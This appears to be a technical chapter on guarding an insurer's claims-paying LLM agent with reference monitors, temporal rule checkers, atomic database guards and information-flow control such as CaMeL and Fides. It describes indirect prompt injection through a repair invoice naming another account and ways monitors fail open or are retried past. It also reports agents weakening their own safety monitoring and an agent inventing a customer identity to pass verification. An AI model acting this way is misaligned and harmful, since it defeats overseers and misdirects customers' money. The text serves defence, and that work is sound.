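An *idempotency key* lets the payment service tell a retry from a new payment. The service executes the first request with a given key and ignores repeats. In a design for trading agents published by O'Reilly, the software hashes the decision identifier, the step and the order parameters. It leaves out the market price because the price may change before a retry, which would then get a new key and buy twice. An insurer should compute the key from the claim number and the purpose of the payment, and leave out the run identifier. Otherwise, an agent that restarts after a crash would get a new key and could pay again.

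### Always invoked, protected and small

The standard for a program that guards access to something valuable is the *reference monitor*, which the slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective* trace to a 1972 report by Anderson. The system must invoke it for every relevant action, and it must be tamperproof and small enough for people to verify.

The insurer can meet the first condition by giving the bank credentials only to the payment service and having that service refuse any request the monitor hasn't approved. For the second, the monitor needs its own account on a machine where the agent can't edit the rules, change the stored states or stop the program. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had weakened their own safety monitoring, which is a strong reason to keep monitors outside the agent's permissions. The third condition favours the state machine above over a language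 model, because a claims handler and a programmer could check the state machine's six cells together in a few minutes, and nobody can inspect a model's billions of parameters that way.

### AgentSpec and rules for single actions

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a rule language for checking an agent's actions while it runs. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement action. For example, when the agent is about to transfer money, a rule can check whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, ask the user to confirm. A rule can also stop the run, carry out a prepared action or have the language model reconsider. AgentSpec intercepts the agent's loop before an action, after its result arrives and when the agent finishes. Because this happens inside the agent's own framework, an agent that can run code in the same process might be able to disable the checks.

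In the first of three tests, the researchers gave a programming agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, such as posting sensitive files online. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79 percent. The paper reports more than 90 percent, which is correct without two categories in which the agent's code didn't contain the intended fault. The rules flagged only 3 of 25 programs that leaked information through side channels. Human reviewers judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless.

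In a simulated household, a robot carried out none of the hazardous tasks with AgentSpec on. Without it, the robot completed 15 to 79 percent of the tasks in nine of ten hazard categories. One rule covered 96 of the dangerous situations by letting the robot pour liquid only onto things on an approved list, such as houseplants. The share of harmless tasks completed fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. In the third test, on self-driving cars, AgentSpec passed all eight scenarios. Since the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same kinds of risk that the tests covered, these results are weak evidence about risks that nobody anticipated.

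Evaluating a rule took 1 to 3 milliseconds, compared with 10 to 25 seconds for a whole task. Speed is rarely a reason to leave out a check made by an ordinary program.

### Agent-C and rules about order

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, go further with Agent-C, which checks each tool call as the model generates it. One rule lets a shop's agent open an order only if an earlier call identified the customer and that customer owns the order. Agent-C works in four steps:

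1. The model writes a tool call.
2. Agent-C looks up the current data that the rules mention, such as the owner of the order.
3. It appends the call to the record of the run, and an SMT solver searches for a continuation that satisfies all the rules.
4. If the solver finds one, the call goes ahead. Otherwise, Agent-C discards the call and has the model write another.

In terms of three-valued logic, Agent-C rejects a call that would make the verdict false. When the model tries to finish, the solver checks the run again with an end marker added. Any unmet requirement, such as closing a file the agent opened, then counts as a violation because no later event can meet it.

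If the model runs on the operator's own machines, Agent-C can back up to an earlier point in the call and regenerate from there. With a hosted model, Agent-C has to resend the whole prompt. For one small model on retail tasks, resending raised the output from 359 to 600 tokens per request and lowered the share of completed tasks from 42 to 37 percent.

The tests used τ-bench, a set of customer service tasks in which a language model plays the customer. These are the results for the model Qwen3-32B, with the times averaged over retail and airline tasks:

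| Checks | Retail tasks without a violation | Retail tasks completed without a violation | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 26% | 333 s |
| DynaGuard, a judge model | 77% | 10% | 494 s |
| AgentSpec | 84% | 37% | 409 s |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53% | 480 s |

Agent-C had no violations with any model in any test. This follows from its design, because Kamath and colleagues prove that every call it allows keeps the run within the rules, and the tests measure compliance with the policies those rules encode. The comparison with AgentSpec is less certain because the same researchers wrote the rules for both systems. On airline tasks with this model, AgentSpec completed 39 percent without a violation and Agent-C completed 36 percent.

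Stronger models gained less. On retail tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 77 to 80 percent and GPT-5 from 71 to 74 percent. The difference was larger when the simulated customer asked for something forbidden, such as a refund to a PayPal account for an order paid by card. On 17 such retail tasks, Sonnet 4.5 took the harmful action 29 percent of the time without checks and never with Agent-C. Newer models may resist such requests better, but Agent-C's guarantee doesn't depend on the model.

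The tasks took 76 seconds longer with AgentSpec than without any checks, although its checks take only milliseconds. Most of the extra time probably comes from what the model does after a rejection, and from conversations that continue because the agent has not yet failed.

### The verifier tax

Several researchers have asked whether checks make agents finish fewer tasks. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, uses "verifier tax" to mean that an agent whose unsafe actions are mostly blocked still completes few tasks safely. The survey also lists the claim that enforcement reduces safe completions. Its source is *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which instead uses the term for the additional model calls and tokens that checking requires.

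Sah and colleagues ran 2,970 τ-bench conversations with two models. In the full version of their system, one copy of the model planned, a second acted and a third compared each proposed action with the written policy. The results don't support the claim that checks reduced safe completions:

| Model and tasks | Completed safely, no checks | Completed safely, with checks | Tokens used, relative to no checks |
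|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.8 times |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% | 0.6% | 2.6 times |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% | 2.2 times |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.0 times |

Safe completions were rare from the start, and the checks didn't reduce them or help much. In most violations, the agent invented an identifier. When one customer hesitated to share personal details, the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the test system accepted this as proof of identity. With GPT-OSS-20B, 94 percent of retail conversations contained this kind of violation.

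The paper also reports that the verifier stopped 94 percent of non-compliant proposals in the retail tasks with GPT-OSS-20B. The two figures are hard to reconcile. At that rate, a conversation with one executed violation should contain about 16 rejected ones, but the checked conversations averaged only slightly more than one series of rejections, and nearly every series was a single rejection. The 94 percent figure therefore probably leaves out most of the invented identifiers. A short program could catch them by rejecting any customer number that neither the customer nor an earlier tool result supplied, as Sah and colleagues propose. Dantas and colleagues compared seven systems and found that six didn't address false credentials and the seventh did so only in part.

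When studies measured a loss of completed tasks, the loss depended on false alarms and on what the agent could do after a rejection. With AgentSpec, a robot's completion rate on harmless tasks fell by about 4 percentage points. DynaGuard cut the share of retail tasks completed from 26 to 10 percent. Agent-C raised the completion rate, partly because it gives the model another attempt and partly because the measure already counted every task with a violation as a failure. This evidence is early. Dantas and colleagues call runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, but they give seven of the field's nine main claims their lowest certainty rating, including the claim about the verifier tax.

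### Blocking, asking, repairing or logging

When a check fails, the insurer can block the action, ask a person, repair the action or only log it. The choice depends on how much harm the action can do, whether anyone can undo it and how often the check is wrong.

Blocking an action suits rules that are clear and expensive to break, such as a rule against paying twice. The agent should receive the reason for the block so that it can try something permitted. In one of Sah and colleagues' airline conversations, the verifier rejected a booking change because the agent hadn't checked the customer's identity. The agent then asked for a passport number and completed the task properly.

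Asking a person suits cases that need judgement, but it works only while requests are rare. If the insurer handles 1,000 claims a day and a rule flags 2 percent of valid ones, staff get about 20 needless requests a day and can read each one. At 30 percent they would get about 300, and many would start approving without reading. That higher rate is realistic for general-purpose rules. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which such rules flagged 70 percent of successful attacks but also 29 percent of harmless runs.

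In a repair, software replaces the action with a permitted one, as an edit automaton does. It can safely supply a missing letter, but changing an amount is dangerous. If the agent proposes paying 7,000 euros and the software lowers the payment to the limit of 5,000, the customer receives a sum that nobody chose.

Logging alone prevents nothing, but it is the best way to introduce a new rule. The insurer can run the rule for a month without blocking anything, count how many valid payments it would have stopped, and only then switch on blocking. Logging also suits weak signals, such as an estimate of the probability that a run will break a rule later. ProbGuard, one of the systems in the survey by Dantas and colleagues, makes such estimates. In driving tests, it gave warnings up to 15.8 seconds before a violation.

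### When the monitor fails

A monitor can crash, lose its connection or take too long, and somebody has to decide beforehand what happens then. The system can *fail closed*, which makes the action wait, or *fail open*, which lets it go ahead unchecked. Agent-C fails closed, because it rejects any call that the solver can't confirm, including when the solver runs out of time. The verifier in Sah and colleagues' study fails open, because the system accepts the agent's last proposal after three rejections in a row. That happened in only 28 conversations, but an attacker who knew about it would keep trying until the system accepted the proposal.

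Payments should fail closed, because a customer can wait an hour for money but the insurer may never recover a wrong transfer. In other fields, stopping can be more dangerous than continuing. A language model wrote a driving rule for AgentSpec that made the car brake sharply for every obstacle within five metres, while the researchers' own rule adjusted the distance smoothly.

The payment monitor's states belong in a database that survives a restart. If the monitor keeps them in memory, every claim is "new" again after a crash. The monitor then blocks payments until a new check arrives, but a repeated check on a claim that the insurer has already paid would allow a second payment.

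### The gap between check and effect

Suppose the checker confirms at 10:00:00 that the decision on a claim is "covered". A fraud investigator suspends the claim one second later, and the payment leaves at 10:00:02. The check was correct when it ran, but it was out of date by the time the money moved. Agent-C's guarantee has the same weakness, because it assumes that no other process changes the data between the check and the action. That gap can grow to hours when a person has to approve the action.

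Zheng and colleagues compared several ways to deal with this on a real database, using sixteen operations such as deleting a file or granting a role. Between the agent's decision and the write, their software changed the data. Some changes made the action unsafe, while others were harmless, such as a new audit note on the same record. These are the results for four of the methods:

| Guard | Unsafe writes | Actions blocked after a harmless change |
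|---|---|---|
| Check first, then write separately | 45.5% | Not the problem here |
| Block if anything in the system changed | 0% | 100% |
| Block if the record's version number changed | 0% | 80% |
| Put the safety condition into the write itself | 0% | 0% |

The separate check did no better than no check at all. The 45.5 percent isn't an estimate of everyday risk, because the researchers timed every change to fall into the gap. In normal operation the gap would be short and most changes would miss it. But the last method closes the gap for conditions stored in the record and costs almost nothing, with a median of 0.19 milliseconds per write. For the insurer it could look like this:

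```
UPDATE claims SET status = 'payment pending'
WHERE id = 4711 AND status = 'covered' AND approved_cents = 380000;
```

The database tests the condition and changes the record in one indivisible step. If the investigator has already suspended the claim, the command changes nothing and the payment service sends no money.

The guard blocks only the hazards its condition covers. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that the declared conditions didn't cover, and all five got through. If the insurer keeps fraud warnings in a separate system, the command above doesn't check them. The bank's system is also separate, so a short gap remains between the "payment pending" status and the transfer. The investigator's software should show that status so that the investigator knows to call the bank as well as suspend the claim.

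Version numbers are useful when nobody can list all the conditions, but the harness must supply them, not the model. When the guard relied on the version number the model had copied into its proposal, 4.9 percent of decisions led to unsafe writes. One small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a wrong number in 44 percent of its proposals. Sometimes that number matched the record's new version after the data changed, so the guard let the action through.

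### Checks by another model

Many builders use a second language model as a judge for questions that a program can't decide, such as whether a plumber's report describes a hidden leak. The results above suggest that relying on a judge model alone is risky. DynaGuard's judge model let through violations in 23 percent of retail tasks, and it blocked so much legitimate work that fewer tasks succeeded than with no checks. In Sah and colleagues' system, the same model acted and verified, so it was likely to miss the same errors in both roles. A judge model also reads the same documents as the agent, so text that manipulates the agent may also manipulate the judge.

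A judge model is still useful if the insurer limits its power. It can raise an objection that sends a payment to a claims handler, but it can't approve a payment that the program has blocked. Its false alarms then take up the claims handler's time, but if it misses a bad payment, the insurer is no worse off than without it. The insurer can measure the rate of false alarms on old claims to decide whether the model is worth that time.

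### Violations outside the monitor's view

Some of the events a monitor relies on may come from the agent itself. τ-bench requires the agent to get the customer's consent before certain actions. To check this, Kamath and colleagues added a tool that records the customer's approval, and Agent-C's rules test whether the agent has called it. If the agent called the tool without asking the customer, the run would still satisfy the rule. The approval is a declared event, like a citation. An insurer could get an instrumented event instead by having the customer press a button in an app that reports directly to the monitor.

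Actions that are each permitted can also cause harm together. A dishonest customer might split a loss of 20,000 euros into five claims of 4,000 euros, each of which is checked and paid once. To stop this, the insurer must anticipate it and set a rule on each customer's monthly total.

The payment monitor cannot detect that the model has misread a clause. If the model wrongly applies the exception in clause 7.3 to the kitchen floor and files the decision "covered", the monitor receives one check and one payment of 3,800 euros, just as it would for a valid claim. To distinguish the two cases, it would also need the dates when the customer found and reported the leak.

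## Keeping untrusted text from steering actions

The payment monitor allows a transfer if the coverage check has passed and nobody has paid the claim before. It doesn't check where the account number came from. A repair invoice might contain an instruction to pay a different account, and an agent that reads the invoice may comply. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The attack can work because a language model receives its instructions and its documents as one sequence of tokens, with no reliable internal boundary between commands and data.

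Training and filters make a model less likely to follow instructions in untrusted text, but *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) points out that such defences offer no firm guarantee. Information-flow control records the source of every value and blocks actions that depend on disallowed sources, regardless of the text's content.

### Labels that follow the data

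Each item gets a label when it enters the system. In the simplest scheme, data from the insurer's own database is trusted (T), and anything outsiders can write, such as an invoice or an email, is untrusted (U). Dorothy Denning's lattice model of 1976 supplies the rule for everything computed from these items. The labels have an order, T ⊑ U, which means that trusted data may flow into untrusted results but not the other way round. A result takes the lowest label that is at least as high as those of all its inputs:

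$$\ell\big(f(x_1, \dots, x_n)\big) = \ell(x_1) \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell(x_n)$$

With two labels, a result takes the least trusted label among its inputs. For example, the sum of ten trusted numbers and one untrusted number is untrusted.

The same rule works for secrecy if each label is the set of people who may read an item. Suppose claims and medical staff may read one letter, and claims and fraud staff may read another. Then only claims staff may read a summary of both.

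Labels are a means to a property called *noninterference*, which requires that untrusted inputs have no effect on trusted results. If x =_T x′ means that two inputs agree in all their trusted parts, a program P has this property when

$$x =_T x' \;\Rightarrow\; P(x) =_T P(x')$$

An insurer could then swap the invoice for any other invoice, and every result labelled trusted would stay the same. For a language model, whose output is partly random, the probabilities of those results have to stay the same. Nobody can confirm noninterference by watching one run, because the property covers all possible invoices. Someone has to prove it for the rules that pass the labels along.

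### An invoice that names another account

Suppose the customer reported the leak after ten days, so the insurer owes her 3,800 euros. The customer database lists her account, which ends in 41. The repair invoice in her file contains an instruction to pay an account ending in 77, and the agent follows it.

| Stage | Content | Source | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Text of the invoice | Outside the insurer | Untrusted |
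| Extracted fields | 3,800 euros, account ending in 77 | Invoice | Untrusted |
| Payment argument | Recipient: account ending in 77 | Extracted field | Untrusted |
| Policy check | The recipient must be trusted | Insurer's rules | Payment refused |

The check blocks the payment without having to detect that the sentence is an attack. It would also block an honest request, and a claims handler could then phone the customer.

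The amount also comes from the invoice, so a policy that required trusted amounts would reject every claim. The insurer has to accept untrusted amounts under some condition, such as the 5,000-euro limit.

Once the model in an ordinary agent has read the invoice, everything it writes is untrusted, even a payment call with the correct account, because the invoice may have influenced any of it. CaMeL and Fides avoid this by keeping the invoice away from the model that chooses the actions.

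### CaMeL's plan comes before the reading

CaMeL comes from Google DeepMind, where Debenedetti and colleagues presented it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It consists of two models and an interpreter, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*. The *privileged* model receives only the trusted request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. For the insurer, the plan might be:

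```
invoice = read_document("repair invoice")
total   = ask_reader("What is the total in cents?", invoice, int)
account = customer_account(claim)
pay(account, total)
```

The *quarantined* model answers the question in the second line. It reads the invoice but can't call tools, and it must return a whole number. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes the tool calls. It records where each value came from and who may read it. Before a tool call, it runs a policy. This is a short function that receives the call, its arguments and these records, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

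The sentence about the account ending in 77 can't change who receives the payment, because the plan fixed where the account would come from before either model processed the invoice. At most, the sentence can change the total. If the request had been to pay whatever account the invoice listed, the plan would have taken the account from the invoice and the policy would have blocked the payment.

Software can also check such a plan before it runs. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, turns the plan into a state machine and checks every path through it against rules, such as one that no money goes to an untrusted recipient. If a path breaks a rule, the model receives that path and repairs the plan before any tool runs. CaMeLoT simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

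### Fides hides untrusted values from the planner

Fides, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the usual agent loop, in which a model chooses each step after the previous one. The software gives the whole conversation a label and stops untrusted data from changing it:

1. *Hide.* If a tool returns a value less trusted than the conversation, the software stores it in a variable. The model sees only a name such as `#invoice_0`.
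2. *Pass.* The model can use that name as an argument. The software inserts the value, with its own label, just before the call.
3. *Query.* An isolated model without tools can answer a question about the variable, and the answer goes into a new variable.
4. *Inspect.* The planning model can ask to see a variable, but the conversation then takes on its label.
5. *Check.* Before each call, a policy tests the label of the call and the labels of its arguments.

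The call and its arguments have separate labels, so a policy can require a trusted recipient but accept untrusted message text. Another policy lets the agent send information only if every recipient is allowed to read it, which would stop the agent from sending a medical letter to the repair firm.

Labels in Fides can also include a data type. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, a choice from a list carries a little more, and free text has no limit. A policy can therefore let the planner see an untrusted "yes" but not an untrusted paragraph. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their benchmark tests because most of the tasks didn't need it.

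### The cost in completed tasks

The usual test for these designs is AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments, and 36 attacker goals planted in the data the agent reads. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent without checks. None succeeded against any agent with policy checks, after Costa and colleagues had removed misjudged cases by hand. This confirms that the enforcement works, but it doesn't test the choice of labels, because the researchers marked as untrusted the same fields that AgentDojo's attacks use, and an insurer has no list of the fields attackers will use.

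The checks also stopped legitimate work. These are the percentages of tasks completed without an attack:

| Agent, with GPT-4o | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Fides, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Travel is the exception because the policy lets many travel tools run on untrusted data. On average, Fides completed 50 percent of tasks, 8 percentage points more than the ordinary agent with checks and 34 fewer than the same agent without them. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, Fides's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew to 16 points. The paper also reports a loss of 6.3 percent, but that figure compares the two agents with the checks switched off. Newer models would probably handle the variables better still, but they wouldn't help with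 tasks that tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, because the policy blocks those on purpose.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two newer models. CaMeL completed 67 and 71 percent of the tasks without its policies and 37.5 percent with them. It resisted 617 of 622 attacks without policies and all 588 with them, so most of the protection came from separating planning from reading. The completion rates are based on 16 tasks, each run three times, and their margins of error exceed 20 percentage points.

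### Influence that labels miss

An agent can reveal confidential information without copying it. Suppose it writes to the repair firm only if the customer's file contains a medical report. Even if the message contains nothing confidential, its arrival reveals that the report exists. The tracking in Fides enforces *explicit secrecy*, which covers copied data but not such hints. Costa and colleagues consider full noninterference too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any action that outsiders can observe once the agent has read a secret.

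CaMeL tracks conditions that depend on secrets, but Garby and colleagues found gaps. CaMeL raises a variable's label only when the program assigns a new value, although a skipped assignment can reveal just as much. Its retry loop also runs outside the tracked interpreter, so repeated failures can leak information bit by bit.

Their alternative, LLMbda, is a small programming language whose interpreter labels every value and the conversation itself. They proved a form of noninterference for every program in the language, including programs a model writes during the run, and checked the proof in Lean. The theorem still allows one leak, through whether the program finishes.

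Randori, an agent written in LLMbda, resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks across three models. With GPT-5.2, it completed 75 percent of the banking tasks, twice CaMeL's rate when CaMeL enforced its policies. However, Randori applied only a subset of those policies and could relabel some data as trusted. Without relabelling, its completion rate fell by 10 percentage points on one of the two models tested and 13 on the other.

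Labels also have to stay with data as it moves between components. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) considers agents that give each other tasks. If one agent writes a value from an email into its instruction to another, the value loses its label. The paper's Multi-CaMeL passes values separately from the instruction, with their labels attached. Labels can also be lost when data is saved to a database. If the agent copies an account number from an email into the customer record in March, and the record counts as trusted, the agent will treat that number as trusted in June. The insurer should store the label with the number.

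NeuroTaint (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026, *Ghost in the Agent*) searches the log after a run for lost connections. It compares meanings to find paraphrased content and follows content through stored memory. If it finds no copied content, it removes the suspected source and tests whether the agent would still have acted. On 400 researcher-written scenarios, half of them with real influence, NeuroTaint had an F1 score of 0.928, compared with 0.522 for a baseline modelled on Fides.

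The comparison puts Fides at a disadvantage. The Fides baseline treats any path from an untrusted source to an action as influence, which is reasonable caution before a payment but a poor way to establish what happened. It raised no alarms in four of the 20 agent frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. NeuroTaint missed 13 of the 200 real cases, and it can't stop a payment because it runs after the agent has acted.

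### Learning which sources are normal

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) replaces handwritten policies with patterns from earlier runs. A classifier checks where each of an action's arguments came from, then allows the action, blocks it or leaves it undecided. A list of known values from trusted sources resolves some of the undecided cases, and a language model judges the rest.

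On tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, Agent-Sentry allowed 95.1 percent of legitimate runs and blocked 94.3 percent of attacks. CaMeL's figures were 31.0 and 99.3 percent. But Agent-Sentry was tested on the same runs that supplied its rules, and on new runs it allowed 87.1 percent and blocked 93.2 percent. The comparison also favors Agent-Sentry because it only had to let recorded runs pass, whereas CaMeL can't work from recordings and had to carry out the tasks itself.

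For the insurer, Agent-Sentry has two weaknesses. The agent's own model reports the source of each argument, so the links are declared rather than instrumented, though the software checks some of them against the source texts. Sequeira and colleagues concede that the judge may accept a fake invoice that looks genuine except for the attacker's account number. A fixed rule requiring the recipient's account to come from the customer database would stop that payment.

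### Who may relabel data

Without relabelling, labels spread until the agent can do almost nothing. One response is to label more precisely. Costa and colleagues describe methods that estimate which inputs influenced a model's answer and pass on only those inputs' labels, although relying on an estimate weakens the guarantee. The other is *endorsement*, which means deliberately relabelling untrusted data as trusted.

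In LLMbda, endorsement (raising the trust in a value) is an explicit command, so an auditor can find every use of it. Garby and colleagues also prove that endorsement can't weaken the protection of secrets. In Randori, the model selects what to endorse when it writes the plan, before outside text can influence the choice.

A common argument for endorsement is that a short answer can't contain an instruction. If the isolated model must choose from n options, an attacker can convey at most log₂ n bits, or three bits for eight kinds of letter. That limits new instructions, but the number of bits doesn't measure financial harm. Whether the leak was hidden is a single bit, and whether the insurer pays 3,800 euros depends on it. An amount of up to 5,000 euros, specified to the cent, carries about 19 bits, but an attacker who inflates a 3,800-euro invoice could gain at most 1,200 euros. The insurer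 should therefore base its endorsement rules on the money at risk. For example, it could accept amounts close to an independent estimate and have a claims handler confirm every new bank account by phone.

### False facts without instructions

A label records where a statement came from but doesn't show whether it is true. If the invoice charges 4,800 euros for work that cost 3,800, the insurer overpays by 1,000 euros, even though the invoice contains no instruction for the system to resist. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious email could cause an empty summary without changing which tools the agent calls. They excluded attacks that changed only text from their count of successful attacks.

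A stricter policy could require trusted arguments as well as a trusted choice of action, but it would end automatic payments based on invoices. Requiring a second source, such as an estimate from an assessor the insurer chose, is more practical. Labels still help, because the claims handler's screen can mark every fact that rests only on outside documents.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists three gaps in CaMeL: manipulated output, side channels and trust in the initial request. An insurer would be exposed to the last gap if it gave the agent a customer's email as the initial request. The request should be a fixed text from the insurer, with the email supplied as untrusted data.

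### Plans that depend on what the agent reads

CaMeL works best when the steps are known in advance. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right steps depend on what the agent reads along the way. They do in 5 percent of office tasks and 10 percent of travel tasks, but in 44 percent of banking tasks and 43 percent of Slack tasks. In AgentDyn's own tests, which Sequeira and colleagues cite, CaMeL completed none of the open-ended tasks.

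A plan can include branches for different findings, but it grows quickly. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer. These agents' plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo.

When there are only a few kinds of request, the isolated model can choose among prepared plans. It might sort a customer's letter into "new claim", "additional document", "complaint" or "other", and the software would run the plan for that category. A manipulated letter could trigger the wrong plan but couldn't add a step to any plan. Claims handling suits this approach because most claims go through the same steps. A programmer can write each plan once and have a colleague review it, and letters sorted as "other" can go to a person.

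## What the combined system guarantees

Each part of the insurer's system offers something limited, and only under assumptions about the parts around it:

| Part | What it assumes | What it guarantees | What it cannot establish | What record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-context model | The input holds the right documents, uncut | Nothing for a single claim, only a success rate on similar claims | That its decision follows from the policy | Exact input and output |
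| Deterministic retrieval | Same query, settings, software and corpus snapshot | The same passages in the same order | That the passages are relevant, complete or current | Query, snapshot identifier, returned text |
| Provenance log | Components report what they did, and an outsider keeps the latest fingerprint | Nobody can change an entry unnoticed | That entries are true or that none is missing | Linked entries in a hash chain |
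| Constraints | Someone translated the policy correctly | The same field values always give the same verdict | That the rule matches the policy or the values match the facts | Rule text, version, test cases |
| Monitor | Every payment request reaches it, and its stored states are current | It approves no payment that breaks the rule on the values it received | That those values are true | Values, verdict, time |

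Four of the five parts come with a guarantee, but none of those guarantees covers whether the customer's leak was slow or hidden. That classification comes from the fifth part, the model, which has only a success rate.

### How guarantees combine

Engineers combine the guarantees of separate parts by assume-guarantee reasoning. Each part has a contract stating what it guarantees if certain assumptions about its surroundings hold. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that issues refunds. The contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation information, and guarantees that the agent refunds no more than the authorised limit. If the service supplies the wrong limit, the agent can satisfy the contract and still refund too much.

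Two parts form a chain only if the guarantee of one implies the assumption of the next:

$$(A_1 \Rightarrow G_1),\quad (G_1 \Rightarrow A_2),\quad (A_2 \Rightarrow G_2) \quad\text{together give}\quad A_1 \Rightarrow G_2$$

*Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) uses a single "bridge formula" as both one component's guarantee and the other's assumption. The formula may mention only actions that the two components share. The insurer's checker and payment service share the payment request, so their bridge formula can mention the amount and the account, but not the leak.

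The insurer's chain has a gap at the model. To conclude that a payment is owed, the checker would have to assume that the field "hidden leak" is true, but the harness can guarantee only that the model filled the field with "yes", "no" or "unknown". The checker can therefore draw conclusions about the recorded values, but not about the real leak.

### One valid statement about every payment

Take the payment service and the checker together as a gateway. The insurer can then defend this statement: "Every payment made through the gateway met rule version 3 on the recorded inputs." It rests on five assumptions:

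1. *Approval.* The gateway sends no money until the checker has approved the request.
2. *Same action.* The gateway transfers exactly the approved amount to exactly the approved account.
3. *Correct evaluation.* The checker runs version 3 of the rule and computes it correctly.
4. *Faithful record.* The log holds the values that the checker read.
5. *Integrity.* Nobody has changed those entries since.

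Every payment has an approval (1) and matches it (2). The approved values met the rule (3), and they are the values now on file (4 and 5). The *same action* condition is easy to overlook, and mixing up cents and euros would violate it. *CONTINUITY* (2026), which lists conditions for chaining security controls, requires that the permit and the execution concern the same operation, destination and parameters.

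The statement covers only payments made through the gateway. Extending it to every payment the agent causes requires a sixth assumption, that the agent has no other way to move money. The nightly comparison with the bank's records can test this assumption.

For every payment to be correct, the recorded inputs would also have to be true, and rule version 3 would have to express what the policy means. If the model wrongly enters "slow leak: no" for the kitchen floor, the payment of 3,800 euros meets rule version 3 on the recorded inputs, although the insurer doesn't owe the money.

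Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, reach the same limit with a much stronger mechanism. Their agent must attach a proof to every tool call, and a program called the Airlock runs the call only if the proof shows that the call keeps the agreed contract. They proved that the contract then holds throughout the run for any agent, including a malicious one. In their example, a travel agency's agent may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. A language model with a fixed prompt supplies the ratings, and both parties agree in advance to treat them as true. The system therefore guarantees that every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7, but a hotel with that rating may still be bad.

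The parties no longer have to trust the agent, but they do have to trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of what each tool does. The Airlock will also enforce a badly written contract as written. Ciliberto and colleagues state who is responsible for each remaining assumption, and the insurer could do the same. For example, the claims department would be responsible for the rule and the IT department for the gateway.

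### When several parts fail together

Suppose the search finds the deciding clause for 95 percent of claims, the model reads it correctly 97 percent of the time, and a reviewing program catches 80 percent of wrong decisions. To keep the arithmetic simple, a missed clause always leads to a wrong decision and the reviewer never stops a right one. If the failures are independent, the share of right decisions before review and the share of undetected errors are

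$$0.95 \times 0.97 = 0.9215 \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1 - 0.9215) \times 0.20 = 0.0157$$

Of 10,000 claims, the system decides 785 wrongly, and 157 of these errors get past the reviewer.

Suppose someone forgot to load an amendment, and the old wording leads to the wrong decision for 200 of the 10,000 claims. The search finds the old clause, the model reads it correctly, the quotation matches the stored text, and the reviewer checks the decision against the same text and agrees. The earlier rates still apply to the other 9,800 claims.

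| Undetected errors in 10,000 claims | Independent failures | With the outdated policy |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 157 | 354 |
| Two reviewers | 31 | 231 |
| Five reviewers | 0 | 200 |

A single comparison of the stored edition with the insurer's separate register of amendments would find all of the last 200, which more reviewers of the same kind will never find.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, gives a general formula. Let α be the probability that a checker accepts a particular wrong answer. It is low for obvious errors and high for errors that fool this kind of checker. If p₀ is the share of right answers before checking and checkers never reject a right answer, the share of right answers among those that pass k checkers is

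$$r_k = \frac{p_0}{p_0 + (1-p_0)\,\mathbb{E}[\alpha^k]}$$

When α varies, the average of αᵏ is larger than the k-th power of the average, because the errors that survive early checks are mostly the ones that later checkers also miss. In Han's calculated example, half the answers start out wrong, each checker catches 70 percent of errors on average, and the verdicts of any two checkers on a wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. If the checkers were independent, 0.24 percent of accepted answers would be wrong after five checks, but the formula gives 4.7 percent, about 20 times as many.

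If some errors have α = 1, reliability also has a ceiling. The 200 outdated-policy errors cap the accuracy of the insurer's accepted decisions at 97.8 percent, no matter how many reviewers there are. And if checkers sometimes reject correct answers, adding more checkers can eventually make the accepted answers less reliable.

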